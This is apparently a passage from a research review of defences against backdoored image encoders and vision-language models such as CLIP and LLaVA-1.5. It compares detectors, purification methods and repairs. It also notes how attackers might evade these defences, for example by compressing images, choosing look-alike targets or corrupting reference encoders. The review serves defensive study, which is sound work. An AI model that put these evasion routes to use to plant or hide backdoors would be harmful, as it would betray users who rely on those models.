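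Huang and colleagues set s to 5 for the small ResNets and 50 for CLIP and LLaVA-1.5, because in large models the first few embeddings of clean pictures also stay close together. The detector can run on a single picture, but the compromise is harder to choose without some clean ones to measure how often a given setting raises false alarms.

BackdoorIDS also needs about 190 embeddings for every picture. On the experimenters' own graphics card, this took 0.03 seconds with a small encoder and 3.2 seconds with LLaVA-1.5, which added about a third to that model's response time. PatchProcessing took 15.1 seconds on LLaVA-1.5. BackdoorIDS would be much less attractive to a customer who pays a cloud service for each embedding.

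### What would break it

BackdoorIDS relies on a backdoor switching off suddenly during masking. If a trigger weakened gradually, the embedding could move from "airplane" to "cat" in steps small enough for DBSCAN to join into one cluster. A very fragile trigger could also escape detection. If the first few masks disabled it, the early embeddings would be far apart, and DBSCAN's radius could become wide enough to join them. A trigger spread across the image that still worked with three quarters of it masked would never produce a jump.

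The method can make the opposite error and flag a clean picture when its embedding jumps. In a photograph of a small bird against the sky, for example, masking the bird may change the embedding abruptly. If the first masks all fall on empty sky, the starting radius can also be unusually small, which makes later, ordinary changes look large. The false positive rates suggest that clean embeddings often drift less smoothly than the method requires.

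Huang and colleagues did not test BackdoorIDS against an attacker who knew about it, so its detection rates apply only to backdoors that weren't designed to evade it. STRIP was tested against an attacker who knew about STRIP, but we can infer little about BackdoorIDS from that test, because the attacker manipulated class probabilities, which BackdoorIDS doesn't use.

On the BadCLIP ViT, the detector still worked under mild JPEG compression but failed completely below a quality of 40 on a scale where 100 is best. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the loss of fine detail in larger pictures. On BadEncoder's small pictures, detection fell slightly at a quality of 20, but the attack did not succeed more often, so the compression had probably disabled the trigger too. Huang and colleagues do not report a similar check for BadCLIP. If its trigger still works at low quality, an attacker could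 get past the detector just by compressing the picture.

### Cleaning a picture instead of rejecting it

Disturbing the input can also serve as a defence without any detection. The user alters every incoming picture enough to destroy any trigger it might contain, repairs the damage and passes the result to the model. A cat picture with a trigger may then be classified correctly as a cat, whereas a detector can only reject it.

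*Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) describes two such methods, ZIP and SampDetox, which repair pictures with a diffusion model, an image generator that has learned to turn noisy pictures into clean ones. ZIP blurs the picture or removes its colour, then uses the diffusion model to restore what was lost. SampDetox adds light noise everywhere to disrupt faint triggers. It then looks for visible triggers, adds much stronger noise where it finds them, and uses the diffusion model to remove the noise.

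Huang and colleagues compared both methods with rejecting the pictures that BackdoorIDS flagged. Each cell of the table lists the attack success rate, then clean accuracy, both in percent. For BadVision, the second number is a caption quality score.

| Setting | No defence | ZIP | SampDetox | Rejection by BackdoorIDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 99.5 / 79.1 | 15.9 / 62.2 | 11.4 / 63.5 | 4.5 / 65.7 |
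| DRUPE | 83.1 / 75.0 | 21.2 / 62.0 | 14.4 / 60.9 | 7.6 / 56.0 |
| BadCLIP, ResNet-50 | 99.6 / 57.5 | 48.3 / 45.2 | 32.2 / 49.0 | 6.9 / 42.5 |
| BadCLIP, ViT | 100.0 / 61.4 | 54.7 / 47.5 | 46.6 / 49.3 | 4.1 / 46.9 |
| BadVision | 99.0 / 85.3 | 82.0 / 72.3 | 44.0 / 67.6 | 3.0 / 68.7 |

Rejection stopped many more attacks than cleaning in every setting. Cleaning left about a third to a half of the BadCLIP attacks working, and ZIP hardly affected BadVision. Cleaning was modestly more accurate on BadCLIP, but not on BadEncoder. The reported accuracy for DRUPE with BackdoorIDS is probably too low. According to the same paper, the detector accepted 9,860 of the 11,998 clean pictures, and the classifier labelled 78.03% of those correctly. That is about 64% of all the clean pictures, higher than with either cleaning method.

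Diffusion cleaning may be especially weak against visible patches. *Mask and Restore* (2023) tested DiffPure, an earlier diffusion method designed to remove imperceptible changes, and found that it removed triggers only partly. DiffPure also altered details that matter for tasks such as recognising faces. Similarly, stronger blurring disabled more triggers but lowered accuracy on clean images.

Cleaning worked much better in a later test with an invisible trigger. In *SemPurify*, Yu, Meerza and colleagues (2026) tried ZIP and SampDetox on the other attack called BadCLIP. On Caltech101, ZIP reduced the attack's success rate from 98.3% to 1.1%, and SampDetox reduced it to 0.33%. After cleaning, about 91% of the triggered pictures got their correct label, up from 2.6%. The difference from Huang and colleagues' results is probably due to the triggers, since a faint pattern is easier to remove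 than a solid patch, but the experiments differed in other ways too.

A low attack success rate doesn't show that the cleaned pictures are still usable. In tests on traffic-sign classifiers, SampDetox cut the average attack success rate to 5.3%, but the classifiers labelled only 47% of the triggered signs correctly after cleaning. Their accuracy on signs without triggers fell from 98% to 52%. With ZIP, they correctly labelled 75% of the signs with triggers and 81% of those without.

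Yu and colleagues designed their own method, SemPurify, to preserve more of a picture's content. Before blurring the picture, it uses an image-tagging model to record what the picture shows, in words and in a more detailed numerical form. A diffusion model then repairs the blurred picture using this record as a guide. On the traffic signs, the classifiers correctly labelled 86% of the repaired triggered pictures and 91% of the clean ones. SemPurify took about half a second per picture, compared with 1 second for ZIP and 12 for SampDetox. However, the user has to trust the tagging model, which could have a backdoor of its own.

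A defense can also repair only the suspicious part of a picture. *Region-Level Black-Box Defense Against Stealthy Embedding-Space Backdoors in CLIP* (Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy, 2026) introduces CLIPGuard, which masks one grid square at a time and measures how far the embedding moves. It then outlines objects or shapes in the squares that move it most when masked, and tries repainting each outlined region. If repainting a region moves the embedding a long way and makes the picture match its original top captions less well, CLIPGuard treats the region as a trigger and keeps the repainted version.

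Across four attacks on STL10 pictures, CLIPGuard reduced the average success rate from 98.4% to 3.2%, while clean accuracy fell from 90.0% to 84.0%. One attack blended its trigger over the whole picture, and its success rate fell to 6.2%, which is surprising because CLIPGuard repaints only selected regions. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy don't explain this result. They compared CLIPGuard with methods that repair the model, not with ZIP, SampDetox or BackdoorIDS, so it isn't clear whether repainting selected regions works better than cleaning or rejecting the whole picture.

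## Does rebuilding an image from its embedding reveal a trigger?

A defender can also check a picture by trying to rebuild it from its embedding, using a decoder, a second network the defender trains to turn embeddings back into pictures. Given the embedding of a clean cat photograph, the decoder should produce something like a cat. If a trigger has moved the embedding in among those of airplanes, the decoder should produce something more like an airplane. A large difference between a picture and its reconstruction is therefore a sign of an active backdoor.

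DeDe uses a decoder to rebuild images from their embeddings. Hou and colleagues released it in November 2024 and presented it at CVPR, a computer vision conference, in June 2025. Similar pictures get nearby embeddings, so each region of the embedding space corresponds roughly to one kind of picture, and the decoder learns to produce that kind of picture from embeddings in the region. Hou and colleagues expect it to learn this normal correspondence and not the backdoor's, because most of the pictures in any one region look alike. If nearly all the embeddings in a region come from airplanes, the decoder learns to draw airplanes from embeddings in that region.

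### How DeDe works

An embedding alone is not enough to rebuild even a clean picture. A 32 × 32 colour picture consists of 3,072 numbers, which a ResNet-18 encoder usually reduces to 512. Training also makes the encoder ignore changes of colour and framing, so a ginger cat and a grey one may have nearly the same embedding. A decoder given only the embedding would get the colours and background of many clean pictures wrong, so its errors would be large with or without a trigger. DeDe therefore also gives the decoder a few small pieces of the original picture.

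This idea comes from masked autoencoders, networks that learn to fill in the hidden parts of a picture. In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners*, He, Chen and colleagues (2021) cut each picture into 196 patches, hid 80% of them, and reconstructed plausible pictures from the remaining 39. They argue that most of the picture must be hidden because neighbouring patches are so alike that the network could fill a few gaps by copying from the surroundings, without recognising what the picture shows.

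DeDe combines the visible patches with the embedding. Training repeats these steps on a set of auxiliary pictures, which need no labels:

1. Run each picture through the suspect encoder, whose weights stay fixed, to get its embedding.
2. Cut the picture into patches and hide a random 90% of them.
3. Pass the visible patches and their positions through a small network, the patch encoder.
4. Give the decoder the embedding and the patch encoder's output, and have it draw the whole picture.
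5. Adjust the decoder and the patch encoder to make the drawing closer to the original.

If f is the suspect encoder, $h_e$ the patch encoder, $h_d$ the decoder and $M_\alpha$ a mask that hides a share α of the picture, the reconstruction of picture x is:

$$\hat{x} = h_d\big(f(x),\; h_e(M_\alpha \odot x)\big)$$

Training minimises the average squared error over the auxiliary data D:

$$L = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{x \in D} \|x - \hat{x}\|^2$$

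When DeDe checks a new picture, it multiplies the share of it that is hidden by 1.1, from 90% in training to 99%, which makes the reconstruction depend more on the embedding. It flags the picture if the squared error of the reconstruction is more than 1.5 times the training average. The cutoff also has to allow for the extra masking, which makes clean pictures harder to rebuild than they were in training.

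### How many patches the decoder sees

The 2024 version of Hou and colleagues' paper uses 4 × 4 pixel patches for small pictures, which divides a 32 × 32 picture into 64 patches. Hiding 90% of them in training leaves 6.4 patches, and hiding 99% in use leaves 0.64, so the program has to round. MMPretrain, a code library that includes a masked autoencoder, rounds down, which would leave six patches in training and none in use. If DeDe's code does the same, the decoder works from the embedding alone when it checks a small picture. If it rounds up, the decoder also gets one patch of 16 pixels.

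Larger pictures can leave the decoder with more visible patches. The published version of the paper gives patch sizes from 4 to 32 pixels across, for pictures up to 224 × 224. The table shows the number of visible patches, rounded down.

| Picture | Patch | Total patches | Visible in training (90% hidden) | Visible in use (99% hidden) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 | 4 × 4 | 64 | 6 | 0 |
| 224 × 224 | 32 × 32 | 49 | 4 | 0 |
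| 224 × 224 | 16 × 16 | 196 | 19 | 1 |
| 224 × 224 | 4 × 4 | 3,136 | 313 | 31 |

Apart from the trigger, a triggered picture of a cat still shows a cat. If the decoder saw too many of the picture's patches, it could rebuild the cat without the embedding, as an ordinary masked autoencoder does, and a corrupted embedding would make little difference to the reconstruction error. Hou and colleagues report that DeDe's results are generally stable when training hides between 75% and 95% of the picture.

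Chen and colleagues, who developed the rival detector DEFUSE, found signs of this problem in August 2026. They ran DeDe on 32 × 32 traffic signs with triggers of several sizes, which all worked about equally well. The smaller the trigger, the better the reconstructions and the harder it was to tell triggered pictures from clean ones. With a trigger of size 4, the reconstructions closely resembled the originals and DeDe's AUC fell to 0.824, although the attack still succeeded 96% of the time. Chen and colleagues attribute this to a small trigger leaving more of the clean picture for the decoder to use.

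Another possible explanation is that the squared error includes the trigger's own pixels. If size 4 means a 4 × 4 square, the trigger covers 1.6% of the picture, whereas BadEncoder's 10 × 10 square covers 9.8%. A decoder that reproduced the sign correctly but left out the trigger would have a larger error on the larger trigger, regardless of the embedding. Running the same triggered pictures through a clean encoder would help separate the two effects, but Hou and colleagues' results tables give no DeDe scores for a clean encoder.

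### Results with matching auxiliary data

In the main test, Hou and colleagues trained DeDe on pictures from the dataset they had used to insert the backdoor. This was CIFAR10 for the first three attacks in the table and ImageNet for the two attacks on CLIP. They also tried auxiliary pictures from a different dataset. The main test set had 10,000 pictures, half of them with the trigger. A second set of 10,000 had the trigger on 1% of its pictures.

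| Attack | AUC, half triggered | AUC, 1% triggered |
|---|---|---|
| BadEncoder | 0.981 | 0.978 |
| CTRL | 0.912 | 0.898 |
| DRUPE | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| Early CLIP backdoor (patch) | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| BadCLIP (invisible trigger) | 0.925 | 0.903 |

DeDe scored higher than ASSET on all five attacks when half the pictures were triggered. Its biggest advantage was on the early CLIP backdoor, where ASSET did little better than guessing. When 1% were triggered, ASSET did slightly better than DeDe on BadCLIP. DeDe's two lowest scores were on the two attacks with invisible triggers, but both were well above guessing.

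Hou and colleagues also measured how well DeDe protects a downstream classifier. They put the trigger on 1% of the classifier's training pictures, then used DeDe to filter both the training and the test pictures. On CIFAR10, this cut the success rates of four attacks from at least 95% to less than 5% and changed clean accuracy by at most two percentage points. BadCLIP still succeeded 30.5% of the time, compared with 11.7% when the classifier was trained on clean pictures. The 30.5% is also hard to reconcile with DeDe's reported detection rate of 85% on BadCLIP, which would leave at most 15% of the attacks working. The two figures probably come from different cutoffs.

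With DRUPE, the reconstructions contained the trigger pattern. With the early CLIP backdoor, they were mostly similar to the originals but had a grid of missing pixels. The error was large enough in both cases for DeDe to flag the images, but the examples described in the paper don't quite fit the premise, because they don't show one object reconstructed as another, such as a cat as an airplane. DeDe may therefore detect a corrupted embedding even when the decoder doesn't produce an image of the target.

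### Why blending in does not defeat it

DeDe compares each picture only with its own reconstruction, so it doesn't rely on the gap between clean and triggered embeddings that DRUPE removes. Removing that gap may even help DeDe, because the more closely a triggered cat picture's embedding resembles a real airplane's, the more reliably the decoder should produce an airplane. DeDe's AUC of 0.997 on DRUPE is consistent with this.

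Embeddings far from all clean ones can be more troublesome, because the decoder was not trained on that region and could produce anything there, including a good copy of the input. Bouman and Heskes (2025), in *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*, proved that this can happen in simple networks trained to compress and rebuild their inputs. For example, a network trained on points like (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3) might store each one as a position along the diagonal. It will then rebuild (100, 100) perfectly, although that point is far from all the training data, but it will rebuild (1, 3) as (2, 2), with a squared error of 2. The error measures how well an input fits the pattern the network learned, which is not the same as how unusual the input is. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (2026) also warns that such networks may rebuild unfamiliar anomalies with little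 error.

The proof doesn't directly apply to DeDe, whose encoder stays fixed and learned a different task. But Hou and colleagues did have to adapt DeDe for CTRL, because they found CTRL's triggered embeddings outside the normal region. They added random-noise images to fill the outlying part of the embedding space, which they defined as everything beyond the length of 99% of the embeddings. A decoder trained this way should produce something like noise when given an embedding from that area. They also hid only 75% of each image during training, leaving 16 of 64 patches visible. Under the usual rule, 82.5% would then be hidden in use, leaving 11 patches visible.

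A defender who doesn't know which attack they face wouldn't know to make these changes. DeDe therefore reached its AUC of 0.912 on CTRL with some knowledge of the attack, and it might do worse with the default settings.

Blending would defeat DeDe if a triggered embedding kept enough detail to rebuild the cat while causing the classifier to output "airplane". This may be possible, since a classifier can use only part of the information in an embedding. All five attacks in the main test predate DeDe, so the test doesn't measure how well DeDe detects backdoors designed to evade it.

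### Clean pictures that are hard to rebuild

DeDe also assumes that the decoder rebuilds clean pictures well, but some are hard to rebuild. A photograph of a shop window full of lettering has many sharp edges, and drawing them slightly out of place produces a large squared error. A plain blue sky is easy to rebuild. DeDe could therefore flag the clean shop window and miss a triggered picture with little detail.

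Chen and colleagues measured this effect on 150,000 captioned pictures from the web. They rebuilt each picture from its embedding with a diffusion model and ranked the pictures by squared error. The pictures with the largest errors had strong contrast, text, logos or clutter, while those with the smallest were smooth scenes with large, uniform backgrounds. Simple statistics such as contrast and local texture accounted for about half of the variation in the error. DeDe uses the same kind of error and doesn't correct for a picture's complexity, although the study didn't measure DeDe's own reconstructions.

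They also compared ways of scoring the same reconstructions. Against the early CLIP backdoor, the AUC was 0.735 when they compared pixels and 0.997 when they compared the images' content using DINOv2, a published encoder. For BadEncoder, the figures were 0.689 and 0.931. The experiment probably exaggerates the weakness of DeDe's scoring, because a diffusion model invents plausible details that need not match the original, whereas DeDe's decoder learns to match the pixels. It still shows that a reconstruction can contain evidence of a backdoor that pixel error mostly misses.

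Chen and colleagues add a mathematical argument for why pixel errors become less informative in larger pictures. If z is a list of n independent random numbers from a standard bell curve, then as n grows:

$$\frac{\|z\|}{\sqrt{n}} \to 1$$

Lists of the same size therefore have almost the same length. The lengths typically vary by about 1.3% for the 3,072 numbers in a 32 × 32 colour picture, and by about 0.2% for the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 picture. The distance between two such lists is just as predictable, so a defender would learn little from it. But this calculation assumes random noise, and neighbouring pixels in photographs are closely related, so the distances between real pictures vary much more than it implies.

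Hou and colleagues included clean pictures in all their tests, but their tables don't separate complex pictures from plain ones. Huang and colleagues blame complexity for DeDe catching only 7% of BadVision's triggered pictures in their test.

### A decoder that has seen the trigger

If some of the auxiliary pictures carry the trigger, the decoder may learn to rebuild triggered pictures too. Bouman and Heskes cite several earlier studies in which networks readily rebuilt anomalies in their training data. Hou and colleagues argued in 2024 that a low poison rate keeps the decoder from learning to rebuild triggered pictures, because the majority of pictures determine what it learns.

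A simplified case shows when their argument holds. Suppose the decoder sees only the embedding, and a share p of the training pictures in one region are copies of the same triggered cat c, while the rest are copies of one airplane a. The drawing with the lowest average squared error is a mixture of the two, pc + (1 − p)a. Its error on the triggered cat is:

$$(1-p)^2\, \|c - a\|^2$$

The error is still 98% of what it would be without triggered pictures in the training data if p is 1%, but only 25% if p is 50%.

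The error depends on p, the share of pictures in that region that carry the trigger, which can be much higher than the poison rate. If 500 of 50,000 auxiliary pictures carry the trigger, the poison rate is 1%. If all 500 embeddings lie among those of 5,000 airplanes, p is about 9%, and 83% of the error remains. But if the triggered embeddings form a separate group, p in that region is close to 100%, and by the same calculation almost no error should remain.

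Even then, a real decoder would have trouble reconstructing the original image, because an attack like BadEncoder gives pictures of cats, trucks and frogs almost the same embedding once they contain the trigger. The decoder's best reconstruction would be an average of all these pictures, which would be a blur with a sharp trigger in it, since the trigger is the only thing they share. That could explain why the trigger showed up in Hou and colleagues' reconstructions for DRUPE, although DRUPE's triggered embeddings vary more than this account assumes. The trigger could also have come from visible patches that happened to contain it.

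Hou and colleagues designed DeDe to tolerate auxiliary data with a poison rate below 1%. However, their results tables don't compare different poison rates in that data, so they don't show how high a rate DeDe can tolerate.

### Targets that resemble the input

DeDe also needs the target to look different from the input. Suppose the attacker's target is an 80 km/h speed limit sign and the triggered picture shows a 30 km/h sign. Both are white discs with a red rim and differ by only one digit, so if the decoder drew the wrong sign, the resulting error might be smaller than the ordinary error on a clean picture. Confusing the two speed limits could still matter a great deal to anyone relying on the classifier.

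Hou and colleagues don't report results by how closely the input resembles the target, so this weakness remains untested in their paper. Their overall scores give only weak evidence about it. If the target is one of CIFAR10's ten classes, about a tenth of the triggered test pictures already belong to it. If DeDe couldn't distinguish those from clean pictures but separated all the others perfectly, its AUC would be 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.95. It scored higher, with 0.981 on BadEncoder and 0.997 on DRUPE. Either the tests contained few such pictures, or DeDe detected them by something other than a change of class, possibly the trigger's own pixels or the differences between two pictures of the same class, such as two airplanes.

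### What it costs

Training the decoder for the DRUPE encoder took 1 hour, 11 minutes and 30 seconds on one RTX 4090 graphics card, with 50,000 auxiliary images and 200 passes through the data. Training took a similar time for the other attacks and somewhat longer for 224 × 224 images. The defender has to train a new decoder for each suspect encoder because each encoder arranges its embeddings differently.

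Once its decoder is trained, DeDe checks pictures quickly. Huang and colleagues, using the same model of card, timed it at 0.024 seconds per picture on a BadEncoder model and 0.99 seconds on LLaVA-1.5. Their own method, BackdoorIDS, needs no training but took 0.031 and 3.2 seconds. At those speeds, DeDe would save the 71.5 minutes spent on training after about 600,000 pictures with the smaller BadEncoder model, or about 2,000 with LLaVA-1.5, though its decoder would take longer to train for the larger model.

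The comparison changes for a customer who pays a cloud service for each embedding. Such a customer could use DeDe, because it needs only the suspect encoder's outputs. Training it would require at least 50,000 embeddings, one for each auxiliary picture, but each later check would require just one. BackdoorIDS needs about 190 per picture, so DeDe would become cheaper after about 265 pictures.

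## Can a trusted encoder or clean data expose or repair a suspect encoder?

DeDe checks a picture's embedding against the picture itself. A defender who also has a reference encoder, meaning a trusted encoder that was trained independently, can instead check whether the two encoders' embeddings of the picture are consistent. *The Platonic Defense*, which Chen and colleagues published in June 2026, uses this check in a detector that can also correct embeddings. A defender with clean images but no trusted encoder can try to repair the suspect encoder by removing parts of it, training it further, or copying its normal behaviour into a new network.

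### Why independent encoders tend to agree

Two encoders rarely give a picture the same embedding. The embeddings may differ in length, and the tenth number in one has no connection with the tenth in the other. But both encoders will probably place a cat photograph near other cats and far from trucks. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis (2024) argues that as encoders become more capable, they become more similar in which pictures they place close together, even when their designs and training methods differ.

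Chen and colleagues checked this on ImageNet with eight models, some trained on pictures alone and others on pictures with captions. They compared each picture's ten nearest neighbours in one model with its neighbours in another and found substantial agreement. Untrained networks with the same designs scored below 0.01 on this measure, so the agreement comes from training.

A backdoor makes the suspect encoder disagree with the reference encoders on pictures that contain the trigger. For example, the suspect places a cat picture with the trigger among the airplanes, while the reference encoders, which weren't trained to respond to the trigger, still place it among the cats. The encoders agree on clean pictures whether or not the suspect has a backdoor, so comparing them is a form of input-level detection.

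### Scoring the agreement

The Platonic Representation Defense trains a network to judge whether embeddings from different encoders belong to the same picture. The network converts the suspect encoder's embedding and those of K reference encoders into vectors of equal length, then lets each vector influence the others. If $h_s$ is the resulting vector for the suspect encoder and $h_k$ the one for the kth reference, the compatibility score is:

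$$C = \alpha \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \cos(h_s, h_k) + \beta$$

Training sets the constants α and β along with the rest of the network. The formula 1/(1 + e^(−C)) turns the score C into an estimated probability p that the embeddings match. Suppose α is 10, β is −5 and there are two references. Cosines of 0.9 and 0.8 give a score of 3.5 and a probability of 97%. Cosines of 0.1 and 0.2 give a score of −3.5 and a probability of 3%.

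The training data consist of matched and mismatched sets of embeddings. In a matched set, all the encoders have processed the same cat photograph. To make a mismatched set, the program might combine the suspect encoder's embedding of the cat with the references' embeddings of a truck. For each matched set and M mismatched ones, training minimises:

$$-\log p - \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log(1 - p_m)$$

The defender needs clean pictures, but not labels, triggered pictures or access to the suspect encoder's weights. Once the network is trained, a low score suggests a trigger, because the network scores a triggered picture of a cat as it would a mismatched set.

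### Correcting an embedding

The same network design can also correct a bad embedding if the defender gives it a different output and trains it on a different task. The program adds random noise to the suspect encoder's embedding of a clean picture, and the network learns to recover the original with the help of the references' embeddings. If z is the original embedding, r the references' embeddings, ε random noise and σ its strength, the network D learns to make this error small:

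$$\|D(z + \sigma\epsilon,\; r,\; \sigma) - z\|^2$$

The program corrects the embedding of a cat image containing the trigger by moving it in 20 steps towards what the network predicts from the references. The result should be close to the embedding the suspect encoder would have given the same image without the trigger, so an existing classifier can still use it.

Chen and colleagues normally trained separate networks for detection and correction, but a single network trained on both tasks did about as well. Correction requires the references. When the researchers instead adjusted embeddings to suit DeDe's decoder, they could stop the attack, but at most 0.2% of triggered pictures got their correct label.

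### Results on nine attacks

In their main test, Chen and colleagues put seven backdoors into an encoder called DINO and tested each on ImageNet, using DINOv2 and SigLIP2's image encoder as references. The backdoors included BadEncoder, which uses a visible patch, CTRL, which spreads a faint trigger across the image, and DRUPE, which makes the embeddings of triggered images blend in with those of clean images.

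| Average over seven attacks | No defence | With correction |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 99.18% | 3.43% |
| Triggered pictures labelled correctly | 0.60% | 66.49% |

Clean accuracy rose slightly, to 77.47%. As a detector, the method had an average AUC of 0.94. One attack, Noisy-Alignment, still worked 18.2% of the time after correction, which means the other six averaged about 1%. Some of the same researchers developed Noisy-Alignment, so they included an attack of their own that their defence handled relatively badly.

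On two backdoors in CLIP, correction cut the attack success rate to zero, and 54.80% of triggered pictures got the right label. The method also responded to adversarial noise, which can fool an encoder that has no backdoor. An alarm therefore shows that the encoders differ on a picture, but doesn't prove that anyone tampered with the suspect encoder.

### When a reference is also corrupted

The defence assumes the references are clean. Chen and colleagues tested this assumption with four references instead of the usual two, corrupting each in turn and then several at once.

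| Corrupted references | Attack success rate | Triggered pictures labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0% | 62.5% |
| DINOv2 | 0.0% | 58.9% |
| AIMv2 | 0.0% | 59.6% |
| VLM2Vec | 0.0% | 59.9% |
| SigLIP2 | 25.7% | 32.4% |
| DINOv2, AIMv2 and VLM2Vec | 3.9% | 34.3% |
| All four | 100.0% | 0.0% |

The defence tolerated one corrupted reference in three of the four cases. It kept the attack success rate below 4% even with three corrupted references, provided that SigLIP2 was clean. When SigLIP2 and any one other reference were corrupted, the rate rose to between 46% and 78%. The four references therefore didn't contribute equally to the defence, and adding more doesn't necessarily protect a user whose most influential reference is corrupted.

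Clean accuracy also fell, to 32.7% when SigLIP2 was corrupted, even though a backdoored reference should behave normally on clean pictures. The experiment may have disturbed the corrupted references on every picture, in which case it overstates the harm to clean accuracy.

Other methods can sometimes work even with a corrupted reference. *CLIP-Guided Backdoor Defense through Entropy-Based Poisoned Dataset Separation* (2025) uses CLIP to help remove a backdoor from a classifier trained on poisoned data. The method still worked when CLIP was also backdoored, even with the same trigger and target as the classifier's backdoor. But the test used a simple patch, which the method could also detect through the classifier's own uncertainty, so the method didn't depend on CLIP alone.

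### What the guarantee covers

Chen and colleagues prove that an ideal version of their score separates matched from mismatched sets. Let S be the suspect encoder's embedding and R the references' embeddings. Then:

$$\text{average } C^*_{\text{matched}} - \text{average } C^*_{\text{mismatched}} \;\ge\; I(S; R)$$

C* is the ideal score. The mutual information I(S; R) measures how much knowing R reduces uncertainty about S. It is zero if the encoders have nothing in common and rises as they agree more, which makes the guaranteed gap larger.

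A second result converts the gap into error rates. If γ is the gap for the trained network and κ limits how widely scores vary around their averages, a cutoff halfway between the averages misclassifies at most this share of either kind of set:

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{\gamma^2}{8\kappa^2}\right)$$

A gap of 8κ limits each error rate to 0.03%, but a gap of 2κ limits it only to 61%, which is too high to be useful. The paper notes that the condition on κ holds automatically if scores stay within a fixed range, with κ equal to half the range's width. But the gap can't exceed the range's width, 2κ, so a fixed range alone can't guarantee an error rate below 61%. A useful guarantee requires scores that cluster much more tightly.

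A more serious limitation is that the proof covers only random mismatches. If the references are given an image of a cat, a randomly chosen embedding for the suspect will probably come from something very different, such as a bridge or a guitar. An attacker could instead choose a target that resembles the input, such as one speed limit sign in place of another, and the network may then rate the embeddings as nearly compatible. Such targets are a problem for DeDe too. The attacker could also train the suspect encoder to keep the compatibility score high. The paper's test of an attacker who knows about the defence covers corrupted references but not this strategy.

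In the paper's results, real attacks appear harder to detect than random mismatches. The detector had an AUC of 0.9999 for one backdoored CLIP encoder in an experiment that apparently compared matched and mismatched sets. In the main test, which used triggered pictures, its average AUC for the two CLIP attacks was 0.95.

### Why keep the suspect encoder at all?

SigLIP2 and DINOv2 are capable general-purpose encoders. A user who trusts them could build a classifier on them directly and discard the suspect.

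The results on CLIP strengthen this objection. With correction, clean accuracy averaged 64.03%. In a smaller test in the same paper, on 1,000 pictures, two backdoored CLIP encoders scored only 50.0% and 47.2% without a defence. Much of the corrected embeddings' quality may therefore come from the references. Chen and colleagues compared their method with other defences, but comparing it with a classifier built on the two references alone would be more revealing.

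Replacing a suspect encoder with a trusted one can be expensive, because models built on the original may need retraining. The language model in LLaVA-1.5, for example, was trained on CLIP's embeddings and would need retraining to use another encoder's. Correcting the suspect encoder's embeddings keeps them in the format that the rest of the system expects. The suspect encoder may also be better than the trusted ones at a specialised task, such as reading medical scans. The trusted encoders would only need to be good enough at that task to reveal large disagreements with it.

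That reply works better for detection than for correction. If the reference encoders don't distinguish two diseases, the correcting network can't learn from them which one a scan shows. The main tests also used ImageNet's ordinary photographs, which general-purpose reference encoders handle well, so the results provide little evidence about specialised encoders.

### Fine-Pruning: removing inactive neurons

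A defender with no trusted encoder can try to remove the backdoor from the suspect one. Some repairs, including the one by Jindal and colleagues, first reconstruct the trigger, but the three methods below don't need to.

Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018), in *Fine-Pruning*, started from an observation about ordinary classifiers: triggers often activate neurons that clean inputs leave inactive. Their repair has three steps:

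1. Run clean inputs through the network and record how active each neuron is.
2. Remove neurons from the last convolutional layer, starting with the least active, until clean accuracy begins to suffer.
3. Fine-tune what remains on clean, labelled data.

Neither removing neurons nor fine-tuning is enough by itself. Fine-tuning hardly changes neurons that clean inputs don't activate, so it can leave the backdoor intact. Removing neurons fails if the backdoor uses the same neurons that the classifier uses for clean inputs, but fine-tuning does change those neurons. The table gives attack success rates for three classifiers.

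| Task | No repair | Removal only | Fine-tuning only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faces | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Spoken digits | 77% | 13% | 43.5% | 2% |
| Traffic signs | 99.1% | 35% | 92.1% | 28.8% |

The combined method lowered clean accuracy by at most 0.2 percentage points. Any wrong label counted as a success in the traffic-sign attack, which partly explains its higher rate. Liu and colleagues also tested backdoors designed to share neurons with normal behaviour. After the combined method was applied, these backdoors worked 0% of the time on faces and spoken digits and 36.6% of the time on traffic signs.

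### CleanCLIP: further training on clean pairs

Fine-tuning CLIP on clean pictures and captions in the usual way barely weakens a backdoor. When Bansal, Singhi and colleagues (2023) tried this with 100,000 clean pairs in *CleanCLIP*, a patch trigger's success rate fell only from 99.94% to 99.8%. No clean picture contains the trigger, so nothing in the data contradicts what CLIP has learned about the trigger.

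CleanCLIP therefore adds a second training goal. It makes an altered copy of each picture and each caption, then trains the picture to match its copy and the caption to match its own. The total loss is:

$$L = \lambda_1 L_{\text{CLIP}} + \lambda_2 L_{\text{SS}}$$

The first term is CLIP's usual loss for matching pictures with captions, and the second applies to the altered copies. The constants λ₁ and λ₂ set their relative weights. Bansal and colleagues argue that learning about pictures separately from captions weakens the false link between the trigger and the target's caption. Training on the second term alone removed the backdoor but cut clean accuracy from 19.1% to 13.1%, because CLIP lost some of its ability to match pictures with captions.

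When the trigger was a faint picture, the average cosine similarity between the embeddings of a clean photograph and its triggered copy rose from 0.19 to about 0.72 after the repair, compared with 0.80 in a CLIP model without a backdoor.

The next table shows how the attack success rate depended on the number of clean pairs.

| Trigger | No repair | 10,000 pairs | 50,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
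| Patch | 99.94% | 53.00% | 50.32% | 10.46% |
| Patch, captions unchanged | 83.58% | 27.52% | 20.28% | 11.08% |
| Faint picture blended in | 99.45% | 5.90% | 1.74% | 7.20% |
| Slight warping (WaNet) | 99.17% | 0.16% | 0.02% | 0.10% |

Patches, which are often the easiest triggers to detect, were the hardest to remove. The clean pairs came from the same collection as the original training data. With pairs from two other collections, the average success rate still fell below 10%, but clean accuracy dropped by almost four percentage points, to about 15%.

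These models were small and not very accurate. In a more realistic test, Bansal and colleagues put a patch backdoor into OpenAI's CLIP and repaired it with 250,000 clean pairs. The attack success rate fell from 94.6% to 17%, and clean accuracy from 58.4% to 57%.

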